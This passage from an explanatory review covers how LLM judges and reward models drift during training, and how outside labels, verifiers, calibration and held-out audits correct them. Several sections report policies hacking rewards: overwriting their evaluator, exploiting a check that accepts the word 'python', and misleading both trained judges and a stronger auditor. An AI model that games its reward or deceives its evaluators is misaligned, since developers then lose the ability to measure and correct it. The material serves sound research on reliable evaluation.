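| Both rewards | 58.1% |

Outside rankings added only 1.2 points once the criteria writer had learned to separate the answers. Outside evidence may still be essential, because learning to break ties would raise accuracy on these benchmarks even if the model had learned little about quality. The benchmarks count a tie for the top score as an error, and the untrained model often wrote criteria that every answer met.

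On one benchmark with several answers per prompt, accuracy rose from 17.8% to 51.2% with both rewards, while a measure of how well the whole ranking matches the reference rose only from 0.894 to 0.898. The criteria writer is also prompted to phrase every criterion so that "yes" means a better answer, which provides some of the direction that the separation reward lacks.

The finished policy won 67.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 38.5% before training. A policy trained on criteria written by a 235-billion-parameter model that had not seen the answers won 58.5%. The advantage was similar when GPT-4.1 replaced the original evaluator. These results support tailoring criteria to the answers, but they do not compare update speeds. The researchers also warn that repeated optimisation could amplify the blind spots of the criteria writer and the verifier.

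### Learning from before-and-after comparisons

A judge can improve without new outside labels if the training loop produces labels that are usually right. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives these labels from the policy's own progress. After each policy update, the method pairs the new policy's answers with the old policy's answers to the same prompts, labels the new ones as better, and trains the reward model on these pairs.

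The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy and, as the judge, a leading open reward model of the same size. About 60,000 prompts were split into three parts. Training on the first part updated the policy, the second updated the judge and the third updated the policy again, so one full round contained two policy updates and one judge update.

Several precautions limited the damage from wrong labels:

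- The researchers kept the policy checkpoint that most often beat the previous policy according to the current reward model, and stopped if it won less than 60% of comparisons.
- They removed a pair if the current reward model strongly preferred the old answer, by at least one standard deviation of its scores.
- They restarted the reward model from its original checkpoint at each update, and mixed in the preference pairs that had trained the policy.

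On AlpacaEval 2, the policy's length-corrected win rate rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after the first policy update and to 54.1% after the second. With a fixed reward model, the win rate reached 47.2% after three policy updates, although these used all three parts of the data for the policy. GPT-4 was the evaluator for both results.

The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a set of preference tests, also rose, from 84.7% to 85.8% after one update and 87.0% after two. Most of the gain came from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. Accuracy in the other three categories fell after the first update and then mostly recovered. The updated reward model also worked better with a different policy, Mistral-7B, whose win rate reached 46.8%, compared with 42.0% under the original reward model.

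When Shi and colleagues trained the reward model without the before-and-after pairs, using only the older preference pairs, the policy's win rate was 6.3 points lower, even though the reward model's test accuracy was not significantly worse. This suggests that a fixed preference test can fail to show that a judge is weak on the policy's current answers.

This method depends on each policy update improving the answers. If the new answer is truly better in 70% of the pairs, then 70% of the labels are right, and the reward model can learn from the majority. But if overoptimisation makes the new answer worse in 70% of the pairs, the same labelling rule teaches the reward model to prefer the policy's latest exploits. The checkpoint selection and the filter cannot reliably prevent this, because both use scores from the reward model that the policy may be exploiting. The researchers acknowledge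 that overoptimisation may occur if the iterations continue indefinitely.

The experiment shows that updating a judge can beat keeping it fixed, but not that two policy updates per judge update is the best ratio, since no comparison varied only that ratio. Restarting the reward model each time also kept its errors from carrying over directly in its weights.

### Updating after every batch of choices

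In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a loop in which new outside labels arrived continually. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. To simulate human raters, the researchers trained a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on real human feedback and had it choose between pairs of answers.

They worked through up to 200,000 prompts in batches of 64, collecting one choice per prompt, and compared three schedules:

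| Schedule | Answers that the simulator compared | When the models trained |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | From the starting policy | Once, after collecting all the choices |
| Periodic | From the latest policy | Every 400 batches, both models restarting and training on all choices so far |
| Online | From the current policy | After every batch, continuing from the latest weights |

In a full run, the offline schedule trains one judge, the periodic schedule trains seven or eight, and the online schedule updates its judge about 3,100 times. Even the online schedule updates the judge only half as often as the policy, with one judge update followed by two policy updates per batch.

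Asghari and colleagues compared win rates over the starting policy under offline, periodic and online training. For the same number of choices, periodic and online training both did much better than offline training. They note that periodic training improves as the interval gets shorter, but that training new models from scratch each time then takes too much computation. Online training avoids this by adjusting the existing models.

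The paper's best-known result, a tenfold saving in data, came from a fourth method that added information-directed exploration. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers, and 100 small scoring networks predicted which answer in each pair the simulator would choose. The researchers then asked the simulator about the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 of the simulator's choices, this method matched offline training on 200,000. The saving therefore reflects better-chosen pairs as well as frequent updates.

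Even the gap between offline and online training reflects more than update speed. Online training collected choices on the current policy's answers and, unlike the offline schedule, also trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers. The same simulator supplied the training labels and measured the final win rate, so the results show how well each policy scored on the simulator and would not reveal any mismatch between the simulator and real people.

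Fresh labels and fast updates did not make training stable by themselves. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then "tank", in the paper's word. Lowering the learning rate delayed the fall but also reduced performance. The researchers prevented it by adding a small positive number ε to the reward signal:

signal = p − ½ + ε

Here p is the judge's estimated probability that the simulator would prefer this answer to the other in the pair. Suppose p is 0.7 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second. Without ε, their signals are +0.2 and −0.2, which sum to zero. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15, so training still favours the first answer but penalises the second less.

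The policy also had a KL penalty towards a moving average of its own weights. The fast judge was therefore used with a slowly changing reference, and the comparison of schedules did not test the two separately.

### Whether the source of the labels decides the best speed

These findings could be reconciled if slower updates help when the judge is trained only on the loop's own verdicts, and faster updates help when it is trained on new outside labels. Zhang and colleagues' results support slower updates in the first case, since labels from a lagging teacher prevented the collapse that followed when labels came from the current policy. The meta-rewarding loop of Wu and colleagues also fits, because the judge became noticeably more lenient after only two rounds of training on its own judgements. The periodic and online results of Asghari and colleagues support faster updates with outside labels,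 as does the formula Gao and colleagues used to predict a benefit from retraining the judge more often on fresh human labels.

The rule is too simple. A teacher that never updated did worse than one that updated slowly, even though the loop supplied all the labels, and Mutual-Taught improved its reward model with labels from the policy's own progress. In both cases, for at least part of the run, the labels were probably more accurate than the judge that learned from them. A vote over several answers is often more accurate than a single answer, and an early policy update usually improves the answers.

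How quickly the judge should update probably depends on whether the new labels are more accurate than its existing verdicts on the policy's current answers. Outside labels usually are, so the judge should learn from them quickly. The loop's own labels may also be more accurate early in training, but that advantage can disappear once the policy starts to exploit its reward. The judge should therefore follow the loop quickly at first and more slowly later, as the teacher in *Co-rewarding* did.

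Updating the judge frequently cannot by itself repair an overoptimised policy. Wolf and colleagues found that even a new judge each round failed to do so, and the collapse of earlier online methods suggests the same.

None of these experiments isolates how the source of the labels affects the best update speed. *Co-rewarding* changed the reference model along with the teacher, DynamicRubric gave its fresher judge more training, Mutual-Taught did not vary its update ratio, and Asghari and colleagues changed several parts of the training method at once. A direct test would update judges at several speeds, first on the loop's own labels and then on outside labels, with the same number of labels and policy steps each time, and check every policy against an answer key.

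The supply of outside labels also limits how often it is useful to update the judge. If people can label only one batch of answers a day, but the judge is updated every minute, the updates between batches must either reuse old labels, which increasingly describe answers the policy no longer produces, or use verdicts generated within the training loop.

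## Correcting the judge with outside labels and checks

Labels from outside the training loop are the most dependable way to improve a judge, because they can contain evidence about quality that the policy and the judge both lack. Information theory makes this argument precise, but some accounts overstate what it proves.

### The information argument

Mutual information measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. As an invented example, suppose half of a set of answers are correct, and a judge labels both right and wrong answers correctly 90% of the time. Each label carries 0.53 bits of information about correctness, compared with 1 bit for a perfect label. A second judge that sees only these labels, and copies each one correctly 90% of the time, labels 82% of the answers correctly, and its labels carry 0.32 bits. By the data processing inequality, no way of processing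 the first judge's labels could give the second more than 0.53 bits per answer.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to training loops. Let X be the task the model should learn, and let Zₜ be the model after round t. If the model generates its own training data and nothing else enters the loop, then

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

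where I is mutual information. When the policy and judge are separate models, Z has to include both. The judge may still learn something from the policy, but the pair cannot end a round with more information about true quality than it had at the start.

An outside signal S, such as a batch of human labels, changes the limit to

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The last term is the information about the task that S adds to what the model already has. It is zero for a label that only repeats information already in the model, so the most useful labels are those that correct the model.

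The argument requires that neither the step that generates the data nor the step that trains on it use any signal about the target beyond the model's current parameters (*When Updating Stops Being Learning*, 2026). Few real loops meet this condition exactly. In *Co-rewarding*, for example, the training questions came from outside even though the labels did not. Random sampling does not break the condition, because it makes the answers more varied without adding evidence about which are right.

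A judge's information about correctness is also different from its accuracy. A judge that accepts every wrong answer and rejects every correct one carries a full bit of information about correctness, since reversing its verdicts would make it perfect. A model can also use its information badly, and a vote like the *Co-rewarding* teacher's can recover some of what was unused. A closed loop can therefore improve for a while without violating the inequality, by making better use of the information it already has.

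The inequality also doesn't imply collapse, since a loop could keep all its information indefinitely. Li and colleagues argue that limited samples and imperfect training cause losses in practice. They describe, without giving figures, a judge from their own unfinished work that inferred from the conversation what a user wanted and then decided whether the reply complied. As they retrained it on its own earlier outputs, it accepted fewer and fewer of the same replies, until it rejected nearly all of them. In the meta-rewarding loop of Wu and colleagues, the judge became more lenient, so a loop without outside evidence can apparently drift either way.

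### Kinds of outside evidence

Human labels can cover any quality that people can recognise, including style and usefulness, but they include the raters' biases. Wolf and colleagues used simulated raters in place of people, as did Asghari and colleagues.

Answer keys and tests cost almost nothing per answer once someone has written them, but they exist only for some tasks. They can guide training even when the model generates nearly all the data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives the example of self-play, in which a model generates most of the games but the rules still determine the result. A proof checker can also reject an invalid proof, however confident the model is. The harder case is an evaluator that must itself improve, such as a judge of essays.

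A test provides outside evidence only if the policy cannot alter it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic checks, includes an experiment in which the policy could overwrite its evaluator. The rate of this hacking reached 99.9%, while the policy's real success rate was 1.2%.

A KL penalty towards a fixed checkpoint adds no such evidence, and the information argument shows why. Li and colleagues count frozen judges and fixed references as external signals if they carry extra information about the task and do not change with the model. A copy of the model's own starting checkpoint, Z₀, fails the first requirement at the start of training. If the rest of the loop is closed, every later model comes from Z₀ and random noise, so

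I(X; Zₜ, Z₀) = I(X; Z₀)

The checkpoint can help restore knowledge that training has erased, but it can't add knowledge the model lacked at the start. A frozen judge trained on different data could add such knowledge.

### How quickly correction has to work

A small invented model shows why outside correction has to continue. Suppose each round of training adds b points of bias to the judge, and correction removes a share c of the bias already there:

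new bias = (1 − c) × old bias + b

The bias stops changing when it reaches b/c, because correction then removes as much as each round adds. The table starts from zero bias and uses b = 2.

| Share corrected each round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 40 | Never settles |
| 10% | 8.2 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 20 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |

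With weak correction, the first few rounds look much like rounds with no correction, and the bias takes a long time to reach its final level. A single thorough correction helps only briefly. If it removed all the bias and the developer then stopped correcting, the bias would be back at 20 points after ten rounds.

Outside labels can also be biased. If they pull the judge towards a bias of m points instead of zero, the judge's bias settles at m + b/c. With m = 3, that is 23 points at c = 10% and 7 at c = 50%. Adding more labels of the same kind cannot remove the 3 points of bias that come from the labels.

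A penalty for moving away from a checkpoint also reduces the bias, but it reduces real improvement too. Suppose each round also adds 3 points of improvement. A penalty that removes 10% of all accumulated change each round would limit the bias to 20 points and the improvement to 30. Removing 50% would limit them to 4 and 6. Ideal labels would remove only the bias and let the improvement accumulate.

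In the model, each round adds the same amount of bias. If existing bias instead causes more bias, as in Sarr's example of a judge that increasingly favours long answers, correction has to remove more as the bias grows. For example, a bias that grows by 20% a round shrinks only if correction removes more than a sixth of it each round.

### A penalty that did not hold the model in place

In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) tested a KL penalty on a model that learned to write and assess programs with the same weights. They trained a single adapter, a small set of weights added to Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct. In every run, unit tests scored the model's solutions to 311 short Python problems.

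One run used only these scores. The other added a second phase to each round, which turned the same programs and test results into extra training tasks. The model learned to pick the working program from a pair and to repair a failed program after seeing the error message. Repair had 20 times the weight of comparison, and the researchers switched off a third task, judging one program at a time. This run also had a stronger KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.03 instead of 0.02.

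| After five rounds | Tests only | Comparison and repair added |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Training problems passed | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| Held-out problems from the same set passed | 63.6% | 62.8% |
| HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark | 79.6% | 77.1% |

The starting model also scored 79.6% on HumanEval. The run with the extra lessons moved about 34 times as far from that model in KL divergence, despite the stronger penalty. Its pass rate on training problems rose from 59.3% in the first round to 69.6% in the sixth, but its HumanEval score stayed below the starting level after the first round. The programs it wrote during training shrank from an average of 185 tokens to 86 by the sixth round.

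The penalty discouraged movement but set no upper limit, because the researchers wanted to measure drift. It was part of the phase that trained on test scores, while the loss they give for the extra lessons has no KL term. An earlier, shorter trial produced much less movement when they doubled the penalty and cut the weight of the extra lessons by 70%. Because they changed both settings together, the trial does not show how much the penalty contributed.

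The benchmark results are weaker evidence than the movement. The gap of 2.6 points on HumanEval amounts to about four of its 164 problems, and each run used one random seed. The run with extra lessons also made more updates, and no comparison run made the same number. Above all, the model's own verdicts never supplied the reward. The experiment is evidence that learning to compare and repair programs can interfere with the skill of writing them, even when all the lessons rest on real test results, but it did not measure whether the model became a worse judge.

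### Errors in the checks themselves

Checks also make mistakes, and the kind depends on the check. In the studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed, programs that compare mathematical answers with a key almost never accept a wrong one, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, often because of formatting. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Unit tests more often err by passing faulty programs, because they cover only some possible inputs. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

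If errors strike at random, their effect on training depends on the check's discrimination, which is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the check rejects. With a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, correct answers earn an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. The difference, called J, is 0.7, whereas a perfect check would give a J of 1. Algorithms that compare several answers to the same question subtract the average reward, so random errors in the check mainly weaken the learning signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that training still improves accuracy when J is above zero, though more slowly than with a perfect check, has no consistent direction when J is zero, and makes the policy worse when J is below zero.

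Experiments show that training can tolerate many random reward errors. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the best unit-test score only from 0.892 to 0.869, though this was tested with a single seed. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of questions.

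Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are far more damaging. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, a check wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The policy trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it. An error that is rare before training can become common once the policy learns to trigger it, so a low initial error rate is only weak evidence that a check is reliable.

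A developer can also combine two checks with different weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a fast rule-based checker supported by a small language model that reviews "appeals" of rejected answers. This second check can recover correct answers in unusual formats, but it may also accept wrong answers that are persuasively written.

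### Where an imperfect verifier leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens over many rounds when a model trains on its own outputs after an imperfect verifier has filtered them. They proved their main result for linear regression, where the model estimates a vector of coefficients θ*. The verifier has its own belief about the coefficients, θc, and accepts a data point (x, y) if

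|y − xᵀθc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

Here r sets how strict the verifier is, and σc allows for ordinary noise. In each round, the model generates data, the verifier discards the points that fit its belief badly, and the model re-estimates the coefficients from the rest.

The estimate moves towards θc rather than θ*. The expected squared distance between the estimate and θc shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, apart from sampling noise, which vanishes if the number of accepted points keeps growing. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate converges, but it still converges to θc.

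A made-up example with one coefficient shows why training can look successful at first. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model's estimate starts at 7. Filtering moves the model's estimate up to 10, where its error is zero, and then on to 11, where its error is 1. If the model had started at 13, its error would have fallen from 3 to 1 and stayed there. The model ends up better than it began in both cases, but stopping early would have helped only in the first, and the verifier can't be used to tell when to stop.

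Biased labels set the same limit in the settling model. Outside evidence stops improving the training loop once the loop has learned the source's errors as well as its knowledge.

The researchers also trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then on its own filtered output for 40 rounds. A verifier trained on 60,000 real images brought its error score down to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all the real images. Weaker verifiers led to an early plateau or to worse images. In a third test, a 135-million-parameter language model wrote news summaries, and a filter kept the 12.5% that best matched human-written ones. Scores rose and then levelled off over 15 rounds, while unfiltered training brought no clear gain. Because the filter used the human-written summaries themselves, its own bias is unlikely to explain the plateau.

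The proof assumes that one true set of coefficients exists, which may have no equivalent for essays or conversation. It also covers filtering, where an output passes or fails, whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the highest score and so can move towards the judge's largest errors rather than settle at its typical judgement.

### Calibrating a judge with a few labels

Labels can also correct a judge without retraining it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used labels to adjust the probabilities that a judge reports. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct.

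Their judge has 26 billion parameters and comes from FuturixAI, the company where both researchers work. It reads a problem and an answer and gives a probability that the final answer is correct, without writing any reasoning or seeing the answer key. The researchers ask the question twice with the two options in opposite orders and average the results, which removes a preference for whichever option comes first. They then convert the average p into the reward:

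reward = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

The logit of p is ln(p/(1 − p)), and σ converts a logit back into a probability. The researchers fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems, written by four other models, then froze both values. (The abstract's figure of about a hundred labels comes from separate tests, where that many brought the judge close to its best results.) The fit gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, which lowers a raw probability of 80% to 71%, and 50% to 36%.

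The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on this reward for 100 steps and checked each of the 25,600 training answers against an answer key that was not used in the reward. For comparison, they used a judge with the same underlying model, prompt and calibration labels, but took its probability from its next-word prediction. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten bands by probability and averaged the gap between the judge's probability and the actual share of correct answers in each band. The error was 0.074 for the calibrated judge and 0.141 for the comparison judge.

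The calibrated judge also did not become more generous as the policy changed. Its average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, while the comparison judge's was 9 to 13 points below.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random rewards | 72.8% |
| Comparison judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

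The calibrated judge trained the policy about as well as the answer key did. Its calibration error was about half that of the comparison judge, but its lead of 1.3 points was within the margin of error (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1). The training algorithm learns from differences between the eight answers to each problem, and in 57% of these groups all eight were right or all eight were wrong. Neither judge could give the policy much useful guidance in those groups, so better scoring mattered only in the rest.

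Another possible reason is that a is positive in the formula, so the adjustment never changes which of two answers scores higher. The labels corrected the level of the judge's probabilities, while its better ranking of answers came from how FuturixAI had trained it. None of the runs used the same judge without calibration, so the experiment does not show how much of the policy's gain came from the labels.

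Calibration also failed to carry over to harder problems. When the researchers trained only on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key, but one run cannot show that this difference is real. The researchers suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. All the training runs used one seed, one small policy and only mathematics problems, and much of what the policy learned may have come from the judge, which was many times larger.

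### Recalibrating as the cases change

A single calibration can go out of date. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) proposes continually comparing a judge with human scores and rewriting its prompt when needed, without changing its weights. The study used 600 German and English conversations with shopping chatbots, which people had scored for bias, toxicity and inappropriate personalisation. Two judges, GPT-5.4-nano and an open-weight Gemma 4 model, each read a stream of 500 conversation turns.

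The researchers changed the mix of human scores abruptly after the 214th turn. They updated the prompt at fixed points, using only the human scores for turns the judge had already seen. Some methods rewrote the instructions, others chose worked examples, and some did both.

The table shows results for a method that rewrote only the scoring criteria, with GPT-5.4-nano as judge. The figures are medians on a five-point scale over three streams in which items with low human scores came first.

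| Part of the stream | Average error | Compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.37 | 58.0% lower |
| Just after the change | 0.66 | 12.1% higher |
| After the next prompt update | 0.69 | 10.8% lower |
| Final part | 0.52 | 24.9% lower |

The updated prompt was much better than the original before the change but worse just after it, perhaps because it had become too specialised in the earlier cases. The advantage over the original fell in all 12 combinations of method and judge. By the end, all 12 were again ahead of the original, but most by less than before the change.

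Updating as soon as recent errors increased usually worked at least as well as updating on a fixed schedule. For the method in the table, the most responsive setting reduced the average error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47, but required more frequent updates. A less responsive setting raised the error to 0.56.

These tests assume that a human score arrives immediately for every turn, which a developer could rarely afford. No policy was being trained on the judge's verdicts, so the new cases were different but not selected to exploit the judge. A policy in training would also keep changing after each correction.

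### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Outside evidence is easiest to get for mathematics and code, so developers would like to use it to improve judging on other tasks. Moonshot AI used this idea to train Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025. During reinforcement learning, the model acted as its own critic, comparing pairs of answers against written criteria. The developers kept training the critic on the model's current answers to tasks with checkable results, and used the critic's preferences as rewards for creative writing and open-ended questions.

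For checkable tasks, this brings new evidence into the loop every time the critic updates. For essays, the evidence helps only to the extent that judging them requires the same abilities, such as noticing a contradiction or an unsupported claim. A test result gives little information about whether a story is moving. If the critic overrates a certain style, checkable tasks may never expose the mistake.

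Kimi K2's strong benchmark results reflect its whole training process, so they do not show whether the transfer works. A direct test would be to train two policies on open-ended tasks, one with the updated critic and one with a critic that received no checkable results, and have people compare the policies' answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that the developers of Kimi K2 and several other recent models with similar judges do not report whether the judges' scores are calibrated.

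Agnihotri and Kapoor took the two numbers fitted on mathematics and applied them, without new labels, to answers in four other areas: general knowledge, instruction following, graduate-level science and programming. Calibration improved in all four for their own judge and worsened in all four for the comparison judge. For programming, their judge's error fell only from 0.162 to 0.142, and 100 programming labels reduced it further, to 0.090. A correction learned on one kind of task can therefore help on another, depending on the judge. However, the test covered only areas with answers that a program can check.

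## Auditing the judge with evidence it never trains on

Labels that a developer has used to retrain or recalibrate a judge are no longer a fair test of it, because a judge usually does well on examples it has learned from, whether or not it does well elsewhere. To find out whether the judge still tracks quality, the developer needs an audit set, which consists of labels that neither the judge nor the policy has trained on. Although an audit corrects nothing by itself, it helps the developer decide when to stop training, return to an earlier checkpoint or pay for new training labels.

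### Why the test has to stay out of training

An essay on the AI Alignment Forum, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives a hypothetical example in which only 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

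That figure holds if the developer runs the test only after training, discards any model that fails and starts again with another method. On average, the developer would train between five and six models before one passed. The developer could instead penalise failure during training. But if a small change to the weights is enough to pass, misaligned models will probably learn to pass while staying misaligned, and the chance falls back to about 10%. This second figure is the essay's judgement, because it is uncertain how training would proceed.

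The essay acknowledges that a test used only for selection can still become less reliable, since developers use earlier results to choose what to try next. The same problem arises when a developer audits several checkpoints and keeps the best. If ten checkpoints are all 50% accurate and the developer labels 500 answers from each, the highest measured accuracy will exceed 50% by about 3.4 percentage points on average, through luck alone. The developer can remove this bias by auditing the chosen checkpoint again with new prompts.

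Keeping a weak test out of training helps little. In the essay's counterexample, 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, so passing raises the chance that a model is aligned to only about 2%. One commenter adds that training methods may tend to succeed or fail together, in which case trying more of them helps less than the example implies.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held in reserve, and that what a developer leaves out of training determines what the developer can still measure. Developers face the same choice with each label for a judge, which they can use to improve the judge or to test it. If they use every label to improve the judge, they cannot tell whether it got better.

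### An audit procedure

1. Before training, set aside prompts like those the finished policy will receive, and keep them out of both models' training data.
2. At each audit, have the current policy answer a new sample of these prompts. Old answers would test the judge on text the policy may no longer write.
3. Label the answers using people, tests or an answer key. Do not show human labellers the judge's score or say which checkpoint wrote the answer.
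4. Run the judge on the same answers, and count how many correct and how many wrong ones it accepts.
5. Calculate the false-positive rate and discrimination from these counts, and record them separately from the average reward.
6. Apply a stopping rule written before the first audit.

Zhou's experiments included an audit of this kind, with an answer key that no judge saw. In the invented example below, each audit covers 500 answers.

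| | First audit | Later audit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 240 of 400 | 272 of 400 |
| Acceptance rate | 67.0% | 73.4% |
| False-positive rate | 60% | 68% |
| Discrimination | 35 points | 27 points |

The reward record would show only that acceptance had risen by 6.4 points, although accuracy has not changed.

Suppose the rule is to stop training when accuracy has not improved, the false-positive rate has risen by more than 5 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the rise excludes zero. Here the rise is 8 points, with an interval of 1.4 to 14.6, so training stops. A developer who chose the threshold after seeing the reward climb could easily justify one that let training continue.

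The developer might then restore the last checkpoint that passed and have people label the policy's newer answers to retrain the judge. If accuracy had been rising too, it might have been worth continuing despite the higher false-positive rate. If the audit labels go into retraining, the next audit needs new prompts.

### How many labels an audit needs

For a rate p measured on n independent answers, the 95% margin of error is approximately

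1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 answers and a rate near 50%, this is 4.4 points. Comparing two audits takes more labels because both rates are uncertain. If each audit has n answers and both rates are near p, the margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

When the measured rate is near 50%, estimating the change between two audits to within 2 points requires about 4,800 answers in each. At three minutes per label, the two audits would take 480 hours. With that many answers, a true change of exactly 2 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 9,800 answers in each audit. A developer with a few hundred labels should therefore look for large changes and not treat a move of 2 points as evidence either way.

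For the false-positive rate, only wrong answers count towards n, and an audit contains fewer of them as the policy improves. The table assumes that the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones.

| Policy's accuracy | Wrong answers among 500 | Margin for false-positive rate | Margin for discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 4.8 points | 6.4 points |
| 50% | 250 | 6.1 points | 6.6 points |
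| 80% | 100 | 9.6 points | 9.8 points |
| 95% | 25 | 19.2 points | 19.3 points |

Comparing two versions of a judge takes fewer labels, because both can score the same labelled answers. If their verdicts differ on 10% of wrong answers, about 960 wrong answers are enough to measure a 2-point difference in their error rates to within 2 points. Comparing successive policies still takes new labels, because each policy writes different answers.

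Repeated audits also produce false alarms. If each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent audits have a 40% chance of at least one. Lowering the chance per audit to 0.5% brings the overall chance down to about 5%, but keeping the same margin of error takes about twice as many labels.

### Why a stronger judge may not be an independent check

Because human labels are expensive, a developer may prefer to audit with a stronger model that plays no part in training the policy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, published by researchers at Meta and Yale in March 2026, gives a reason for caution. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, as the gold judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scored answers to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

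Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others had been trained on the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps, using instructions the judges had not trained on. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

The policies exploited the non-reasoning judges at every size. Most eventually received the top score from the judge they trained against, while their scores from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, much as Gao and colleagues had found with reward models. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, the researchers tried KL penalties with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, but none prevented this decline.

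With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising. A test of the judges before policy training would not have predicted the difference. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
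|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The 4-billion-parameter judge in the fourth row agreed with the gold judge less often than either 14-billion-parameter judge did, yet the policies trained with it scored far higher. The agreement test used answers that other models had already written rather than answers from the policies.

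The high scores were misleading too. They rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies had reached these scores by misleading judges. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the problem did not solve it.

The effect also appeared with GPT-4.1, a judge that had no role in the experiment. It compared answers from the Llama-3.1-8B policy, trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative-writing benchmark. The policy scored 89.6%, ahead of the much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on a set of difficult technical prompts, but a version trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. The policies that started from Qwen models did not score as high on this benchmark, so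 the effect does not always carry over.

An audit by gpt-oss-120b would have exposed the failure of the non-reasoning judges, but it would also have approved the policies that had learned to mislead it. This is partly because the small judges had learned from its scores and reasoning, so a policy trained against them was trained against an approximate copy of the auditor. GPT-4.1 had no such link to the training loop, and the Llama policies misled it anyway. Keeping a strong judge outside the loop is therefore not enough to make it independent, because it may share the weaknesses of the judge inside.

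People reading the outputs did detect the problem, which appeared consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected. A random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a fault that affects only 3% of outputs, although the reader must still recognise it.

### Coverage and reuse

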